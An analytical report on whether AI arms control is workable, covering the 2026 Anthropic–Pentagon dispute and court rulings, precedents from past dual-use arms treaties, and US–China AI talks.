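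The Pentagon also feared losing Claude in the middle of a war. Michael warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their two prohibitions, but that officers would have to call the company in real time to get them. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the appeal judges at length, says press reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

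Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. It objected to autonomous weapons partly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to attack people without supervision. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. The Pentagon could reply that Congress, not a company, should fix any gaps in the law.

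Anthropic also said it could not sabotage a model already in use. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government offered the California court no evidence against this. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the operation the executive had asked about.

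Commanders have good reason to avoid a supplier they might have to call in an emergency. Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real concerns about reliability, but thought Hegseth had exceeded his legal powers. Whether he exceeded them depended partly on which law he was using.

### Two laws and two rulings

| | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
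|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or other subversion | Also covers someone who may "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

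In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric on social media before the formal process was complete. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for calling it a risk. The government conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than any other "black box" model, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was the kind of saboteur Congress had in mind. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

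In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic might shape Claude in a way that denied the Pentagon some of the model's functions. The judges accepted that the company meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not reach models already in use, but this did not reassure them, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. They also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

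Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

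The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. The majority's view fits the timing, since the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years despite the company's campaigning on AI safety and acted only after Anthropic refused the new terms. It fits less well with a California filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that signing would not have protected the company. The majority's argument about new versions could also apply to every AI supplier, because all of them shape their models through training.

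On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former officials from both Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. They argued that the decision is now the law for every defence contractor, because no other court can hear such cases (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

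### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Eight of them agreed in May to "lawful operational use". OpenAI had announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor on a day when his company had lost the goodwill of its largest defence customer, so the memo is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

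Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers continued to supply the Pentagon.

The switch does not seem to have hurt the Pentagon much. Vincent recounts Michael telling reporters that soldiers using the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than either. Michael had a strong incentive to say this, but by then the department had moved most of its classified work to other models. It could replace Anthropic without ever getting the company's signature. Under a treaty, replacing a company that refused to declare its training runs would not help, because the company could keep training models for its civilian customers.

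To commit AI companies, the US government would need a law that applies to them whether or not they sell to the armed forces. President Biden's 2023 order came close by requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, the same law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. An American president can therefore require declarations fairly quickly, but the next one can end the requirement just as quickly. Inspections would raise a further difficulty, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches.

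### What Chinese companies can refuse

On paper, Chinese companies have much less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data to protect national security. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources once it has declared a mobilisation.

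None of these laws plainly requires a company to build targeting software for the PLA in peacetime. Huawei has long argued that Chinese law does not oblige it to put secret access points in its equipment. But a company could not expect a Chinese court to overrule an order from the security services, and the government can also hurt the company in other ways. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. The regulators also had ordinary financial reasons to worry about Ant, but other executives could easily take the decision as a warning.

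In practice, the PLA seems to rely mostly on money to attract private suppliers, as its thousands of advertised contracts suggest. A firm that doesn't want the work can probably choose not to bid. This freedom is much weaker than Anthropic's because it covers only work the state has chosen to offer on the market. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the PLA's terms and then sued the defence ministry.

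Beijing can also make companies go without things they want, as it did when it limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Smuggling chips into China broke American rules that Beijing had no wish to enforce, so it is poor evidence that Beijing cannot restrain companies.

Bitcoin mining is a better test because, like AI training, it uses buildings full of power-hungry computers. The Chinese government banned it in 2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to about zero that July and August, but was above a fifth again by September. Miners had apparently hidden their locations or moved to smaller sites. Mining computers are easier to scatter than the tens of thousands of linked chips needed for a frontier training run, so the ban is weak evidence of how much power Beijing has over its largest AI companies. But it suggests that Beijing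 would struggle to enforce a low threshold on small operators, even if it sincerely tried.

Beijing could probably make its leading AI companies comply more quickly than Washington could, but it would have more trouble convincing a rival that they had complied. A Chinese analyst can read the 59-page order in the Anthropic case and learn which uses the Pentagon's contract allowed, how the Pentagon tests new models and what its supplier can see. If a Chinese company had a similar dispute with the PLA, foreigners would probably never hear about it.

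### Company terms as arms control

For a while, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon worked a little like a unilateral arms-control commitment. It barred the Pentagon from using Anthropic's model, then the only frontier model on its classified networks, for lethal autonomous warfare. This might have mildly reassured a Chinese official who knew about it, but relying on it would have been unwise. The limit was purely contractual, Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see whether the Pentagon obeyed, and the two parties could have changed the wording without telling anyone. The Pentagon was also free to use a different model, and it soon began doing so.

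A rival also could not count on American courts to preserve such limits in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

The Pentagon's position would make negotiation easier in one respect. If the law alone limits what the armed forces may do with AI, a rival can negotiate those limits with one government without worrying about the differing policies of eight suppliers. This helps only if the government will accept legal limits, and in Geneva the United States has so far preferred voluntary ones.

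### What companies could tell inspectors

A developer knows when and with how much computing power it trained a model, and which versions it delivered to the army. It may know almost nothing about what the army does with them. For example, the version of Claude made for national security customers records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Companies could therefore provide good evidence of compliance with a treaty that limits training, but poor evidence for one that limits use. An inspector would need the army's own logs to find out whether a model had selected targets.

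Military contracts could also make companies less forthcoming. Staff who work on classified systems risk prosecution if they reveal what they know, so a treaty that relied on them to report violations would need the government to authorise some disclosures in advance. Some employees of these companies publicly opposed the Pentagon by supporting Anthropic in court, but reporting a secret violation would take much more courage.

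The dispute gives reason to doubt that inspection would work. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic, had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a security clearance, and could test each version of Claude. It still told the courts that it could not rule out hidden changes to the model. Lin doubted that this fear was genuine. If it was, a rival's inspectors would have even more reason to fear concealment, because they would have far less access.

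### Companies as lobbies

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one, and companies as rich as the AI suppliers would try to influence the vote. Chemical companies had a large influence on the treaty that covered them. The AI suppliers' interests would differ, since a developer might welcome a limit that slowed its competitors, while a chip maker would lose sales.

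The Anthropic case gives some idea of what unites the industry. In a brief supporting Anthropic, four technology groups complained of cancelled contracts and of rules that nobody could explain to their members (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). They were defending predictable treatment of contractors, not limits on military AI. The same groups might well oppose a treaty if they thought its inspections were arbitrary or exposed trade secrets.

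Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects a company's campaigning on AI safety, so an American supplier may still argue publicly for a treaty. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A supplier that privately favours limits on autonomous weapons could reasonably decide to leave the argument to others. Chinese companies have even more reason to keep quiet, and any lobbying they do is probably private.

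### What would show that a government can deliver

The most convincing evidence would be a government enforcing a rule against a supplier that its own armed forces needed. If an American regulator suspended a model over an undeclared training run, and the Pentagon stopped using it without getting a waiver, Beijing would learn far more from that than from a promise. A treaty could allow about six months before the suspension took effect, because the Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that a military can replace a frontier model in roughly that time.

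The rule should also be in a statute that covers every developer above the threshold. A statute that applied only to military suppliers would miss other developers, and a future president could revoke an executive order in a day. In China, the Party can change or ignore a statute more easily, so published penalties against a large company with PLA contracts would be better evidence than a statute. The PLA already publishes some penalties against its suppliers, though for breaking purchasing rules.

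Governments could also hold a rehearsal before signing an agreement. For a year, each would require its companies to declare their chips and large training runs, then compare the declarations with chip makers' sales and data centres' electricity use. Epoch AI has already traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, so mandatory declarations ought to do considerably better. To test whether the regulator notices omissions, a few companies could secretly agree with an independent auditor to leave out a training run. If the regulator missed most of these runs at home, where it can send inspectors and demand documents, a foreign government would have little reason to trust its reports.

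## What earlier negotiations over dual-use technology achieved

Arms negotiators had to decide how to handle civilian industry long before AI. In the 1930s some governments wanted to put the world's large airliners under international ownership, and in 1946 the United States proposed something similar for uranium. Later negotiators mostly left civilian plants with their owners and tried to send inspectors instead.

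### Airliners as bombers

In the early 1930s many people in Europe expected the next war to begin with a devastating air raid on cities. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes how British writers popularised this "knock-out blow", which they thought could make a country surrender within days or weeks. Abolishing bombers would not remove the danger, because the country with the most airliners could convert them. In 1922 the air-power theorist P.R.C. Groves had urged Britain to subsidise its airlines so that they could form the basis of a wartime bomber fleet.

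The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with 59 nations. In July it resolved to abolish bombing from the air, provided that states could agree on how to make the ban effective. In *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, the Spanish delegate Madariaga (1932) listed the measures the resolution required, including limits on military aircraft, publicity about civil aircraft, and an international regime for civil aircraft that exceeded set specifications.

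France had already proposed such a regime, which the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) sets out. Under the plan, only international "Air Transport Unions" could own transport aircraft above a certain weight. Each state would buy the aircraft from their current owners, and international companies would fly them with crews from the member countries. The unions would divide orders for new aircraft among national industries, and the League could requisition the whole fleet to use against an aggressor.

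The weight limit resembles a compute threshold, since officials would only have to weigh an aircraft, not judge its purpose. It also had some of the same problems. The French left the figure blank and conceded that they might have to limit engine power as well.

The plan never came close to adoption. In February 1933 Britain's Anthony Eden argued that abolishing air forces required international control of civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to *Regulation of Aviation*, a newspaper report. In April the United States, Canada, Japan and Argentina declared it unacceptable outside Europe, according to the foreign secretary's statement to the British parliament in Hansard (1934). The conference's Air Commission had met for the last time on 17 March, according to Hansard (1936).

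Civil aviation was only one of the obstacles. *Disarmament, collective security and internationalism*, a chapter on British pressure groups, describes how the conference stalled over French demands for security and German demands for military equality, before Germany walked out in October 1933. Britain's Air Ministry also wanted to keep bombers to police the empire. The foreign secretary said that no government had explicitly opposed abolishing air forces, but that abolition was unworkable without a way to prevent the misuse of civil aircraft. Governments that wanted to keep their bombers could therefore cite the risk from civil aircraft instead of openly opposing abolition.

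*The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), a chapter by the historian Waqar Zaidi, argues that British plans for international control also reflected enthusiasm for aviation and confidence in British air power. Those motives are a reason to be careful with claims from the time about how easily an airliner could become a bomber. Vaynman and Volpe rate military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones throughout the period since 1903.

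Both judgements can be right. The campaigner Philip Noel Baker, whose plan Holman describes, expected purpose-built fighters to be far superior to converted airliners. He thought a League force of 1,000 such fighters would be enough for Europe at first, costing no more than a fifth of what European countries were spending on air forces. A converted airliner was a poor bomber, but it would be the best one left if every country scrapped its real bombers. Similarly, if states gave up specialised military AI models, the general models that civilians use could matter more to their armies.

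### Who should own the uranium?

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that inspection alone could not prevent cheating if countries ran such plants themselves. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies would keep activities the advisers considered safe, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Inspectors would not need to work out why a country was enriching uranium, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation.

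Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June, with penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The United States had only about ten bombs, but it was the only country that knew how to make them. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme while the Americans kept that knowledge and, for a time, the bombs.

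The United States also tried to keep nuclear information from other countries, through a law enacted in August 1946 that was so strict it ended most cooperation even with Britain. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Spies had taken many of the important secrets before the law existed, so the episode is weak evidence against secrecy itself, but it does suggest that a country can lose its lead sooner than it expects.

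The less ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. Civilian industry kept its plants, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras between visits. One benchmark they use is eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb.

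Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the officials mentioned no risk to secrets outside the nuclear industry, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The preamble to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports using instruments at "certain strategic points", which would limit how much of a plant inspectors had to see.

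Nuclear inspections worked best at sites that governments had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without discovering a secret weapons programme partly housed there. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Inspectors under a compute agreement could likewise miss hidden data centres.

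### Chemicals and the purpose test

Many chemicals with civilian uses can also serve as weapons or be used to make them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, addresses this through the "general purpose criterion". Every toxic chemical, and every chemical used to make one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as disinfecting a swimming pool with chlorine. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

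Negotiators added three lists, called schedules, to guide inspections. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest civilian uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Companies must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, and in a normal year inspectors visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection.

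The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban extends beyond the chemicals listed in its schedules, so a new nerve agent is illegal even before it is listed. This mattered for the Soviet-designed Novichok agents. Chemists had described them publicly in the 1990s, but the parties did not list them until 2019, after Russian operatives had used one in England.

Any party can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, including at undeclared sites. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority. Inspectors must get inside the perimeter within 108 hours of arriving in the country. The host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit sample tests to the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose a certain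 number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

Some of this would be hard to copy for AI. Nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory can identify, so a chemical inspector can do useful work even after the host has switched off the computers. Someone inspecting AI research usually needs to know what was on those computers, and the closest equivalent to testing for a chemical is re-running declared work on a trusted cluster.

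The chemical industry's support did much to make the Chemical Weapons Convention possible. Companies earned little from weapons and did not want a reputation for making them. They advised the negotiators, hosted trial inspections and pressed for protection of their trade secrets. The treaty also restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join. The American manufacturers' association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

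Military attitudes mattered at least as much. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI* describes how earlier talks suffered because Washington insisted on on-site inspections and Moscow resisted them. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, after a great change in its leadership but little change in chemistry. Both superpowers were also becoming willing to give up weapons they no longer valued highly. By 2023 the parties had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

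The Chemical Weapons Convention is strong evidence that a purpose test can work when civilian uses are widespread, but Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining in 2013. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear retaliation in kind or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test but no inspections. The Soviet Union exploited this by hiding much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, which officially developed civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

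In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not make it acceptable.

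One of American officials' objections was that the visits would not catch cheats. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. A few cells can multiply into a dangerous quantity within days, and operators can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. But the United States had itself weakened the protocol by pressing for less intrusive visits to protect its secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe this conflict between detection and disclosure.

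Commercial secrecy was a more serious problem for drug companies than for most chemical companies. A drug company may have spent years developing a strain of bacteria or a way to grow it, and a small sample could give a competitor much of that work. American drug makers also saw an unpleasant precedent in the visits Russian officials made to Pfizer sites in 1994. The visits took place under an agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia, although these exchanges were meant to resolve doubts about the Soviet programme. The industry accepted investigations of specific suspicions but opposed random visits.

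Biodefence created a similar problem. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs, using equipment anyone could buy. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat, which is plausible, but an inspector might have struggled to tell this work from a weapons programme. Testing whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks would raise the same difficulty, since defenders also need to know what an attacker's model can do.

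Washington's last objection was that the protocol would undermine the export controls it coordinated with its allies through the Australia Group. The convention promises its parties the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and Iran and several other countries argued that parties should therefore not restrict exports to one another. The controls gave the countries they affected less reason to accept inspections, though a supporter of the controls could argue that they were more useful than weak inspections.

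The chemical negotiators had managed this conflict better. In 1992 members of the Australia Group promised to review their controls on countries that complied with the treaty, and trade restrictions fell partly on countries that refused to join. Access controls can therefore help a treaty if joining it brings better access, but they are more likely to harm it if members expect to stay blacklisted whatever they do.

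### Satellites and the Space Shuttle

A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Soviet Union resumed tests of an anti-satellite weapon in 1976, and President Jimmy Carter proposed talks the next year. *ASAT Arms Control*, part of a 1985 report to Congress, describes three rounds of talks, held in Helsinki in June 1978, Bern in early 1979 and Vienna from April to June 1979. The delegates discussed limits on using and developing such weapons.

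The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans considered it civilian and refused, but according to Vaynman and Volpe, they struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify that the Shuttle would not attack satellites. The Americans also worried that Soviet satellites could conceal weapons.

The two programmes were also at different stages. The Soviet weapon was operational by American estimates, while the American one was potentially better but untested. A short halt would have paused Soviet tests in space while American engineers continued their work on the ground, but a permanent one might have left the United States behind.

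Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difficulty of telling weapons from peaceful spacecraft had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. But according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador on 17 May that year that the talks were making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft. This suggests that the technical problem might not have prevented a narrower agreement, although diplomats have reasons to sound hopeful before a summit and a joint draft can leave out the hardest points. The talks never resumed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States failed to ratify a missile treaty.

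In their missile agreements, the superpowers promised not to interfere with satellites used for verification. This avoided most of these problems because neither side had to say which of its spacecraft could be weapons. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling for such pledges. Other countries can detect violations because the tests scatter debris in orbit. These examples support the view that rules should govern use, but mainly where other countries can observe that use, and they cannot observe a drone's choice of target.

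### What carries over to AI

| Technology | What inspectors could count | Civilian sites | Industry's interest | Who held the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 1932–34 | Aircraft | Airfields and factories | Airlines would have lost their large aircraft | Several countries had bombers |
| Nuclear energy, 1968 | Uranium and plutonium | Few and expensive | Wanted to protect its secrets and its trade | Five countries, which kept it |
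| Chemicals, 1993 | Chemicals and weapons | Thousands | Supported the treaty | Large stocks that the superpowers had agreed to reduce |
| Biology, 2001 | Very little, because germs multiply | Many, some very small | Opposed random visits | Officially nobody |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 | Spacecraft and launches | Few | Still small | One side had an operational weapon |
| AI, 2026 | Chips, but not copies of weights | Few for training, many for fine-tuning | Divided | The United States and China both use military AI |

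Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material, because inspectors can count them. If someone steals eight kilograms of plutonium, the accounts no longer balance. Model weights are more like bacteria, because someone can take a copy, leave the original in place, and make thousands more. Nuclear accounting is therefore a useful precedent for limits on large training runs, but not for preventing an army from obtaining an existing model.

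A large number of sites is less of an obstacle when inspectors can visit a sample. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check 7,000 factories in Germany, many of which could produce both military and civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of Rhein-Metall, which produced artillery while claiming to do railway work. Chemical inspectors are responsible for a similar number of plants but visit only a sample each year. Inspectors could cover the world's largest data centres this way, but small sites used to fine-tune models would be as hard to cover as every laboratory with a fermenter.

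AI also changes much faster than the list of nerve agents. If the parties took as long to update a list of dangerous models as they took to list the Novichok agents, the list would be useless. Following the chemical treaty, an AI treaty could state its prohibition in general terms and use lists or compute thresholds only to decide where inspectors go. A purpose test would still apply when a new model appeared, though inspectors would need better evidence of purpose than they now have.

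AI companies probably resemble drug companies more than chemical manufacturers. Inspectors would want to examine their most valuable secrets, and some of these companies sell directly to the armed forces. But if a treaty let companies in member countries buy chips and sell models more freely, some might support it for the same reason the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention.

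The military conditions behind the successful treaties may be the hardest to reproduce. Most parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a weapon they did not have, and the chemical treaty came when the superpowers were ready to destroy their chemical weapons. The United States and China already use military AI and expect to use more. China is unlikely to accept a bargain that lets the United States keep capabilities others must give up. Whichever country is behind will dislike a permanent freeze more than the one that is ahead, as the Americans did in 1979. The chemical treaty is a more promising precedent for particular uses of AI that neither military values much.

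## How access controls have affected talks between the United States and China

In the biological weapons talks, export controls gave some countries less reason to accept inspections, while the chemical weapons treaty offered its members easier trade. American and Chinese officials have faced a similar problem since they began discussing AI in 2024, because the United States withholds from China much of the technology under discussion. Washington might be able to offer to ease its controls in return for limits on military AI. But the controls might also convince Beijing that any limit Washington proposes is another way to hold China back.

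### From Geneva to Lima

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to discuss military uses of AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its side had objected firmly to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

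Beijing may have chosen to send diplomats because they could raise export controls, which specialists in testing models could hardly have done. If so, better-matched delegations would not have kept trade out of the talks.

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covered no other weapon and included no way to check compliance. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy but not whether to follow it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's.

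It is unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the nuclear statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the meeting with producing it, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting stalled. Both could be right, since a frustrating meeting can still show each side what the other might accept. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, a gap that included a change of American president and a trade war.

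### Three summits in 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company shared the model with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

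Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broader agenda, saying the countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to aisafetychina.

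The talks took much longer to start. Xinhua reported that on 7 September China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in communication about AI. Until then much of the discussion was unofficial. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of meetings between American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities. *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a semi-official meeting on 25 August, where about 40 officials, scholars and business figures discussed AI alongside trade, healthcare and food security.

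On 20 September, during trade talks in New York, the two governments held their first reported exchange on AI since the May summit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side, with the US trade representative also present, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

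Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the "next round" of the dialogue in November, which suggests that Beijing counted the New York exchange as a round. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the countries should each play to their strengths on AI rather than guard against each other.

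The agreement left out most practical details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days after the visit ended, Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) and Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry was ready to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

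### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

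A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision would require somebody to approve each target that a drone attacks. If humans only had to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could order an offensive and leave drones to choose all the targets, so the rule would restrict either army very little.

China's published account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's interview is decent evidence that the presidents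 discussed the subject, but weak evidence that Beijing considers itself bound by any of his three versions.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, spoke of a new dialogue in Shenzhen for sharing methods of testing models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. The reports of Bessent's interview and of Xi's remarks do not mention a separate session of officials, so the presidents' meeting may have replaced the November round.

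### Controls as bargaining power

There is no clear evidence that access controls have either brought China into talks or kept it out. There is no clear pattern of Chinese concessions when Washington tightens controls or offers to relax them, or of talks suffering after each new restriction.

| Meeting | Access controls around that time | What both governments confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US chip controls on all of China, in force since October 2022 | That they had talked |
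| Lima, November 2024 | The same, with new controls from both sides a month later | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | US had allowed sales of H200 chips since January | A plan for a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | China had begun to admit some H200s in August | The dialogue and an incident channel |
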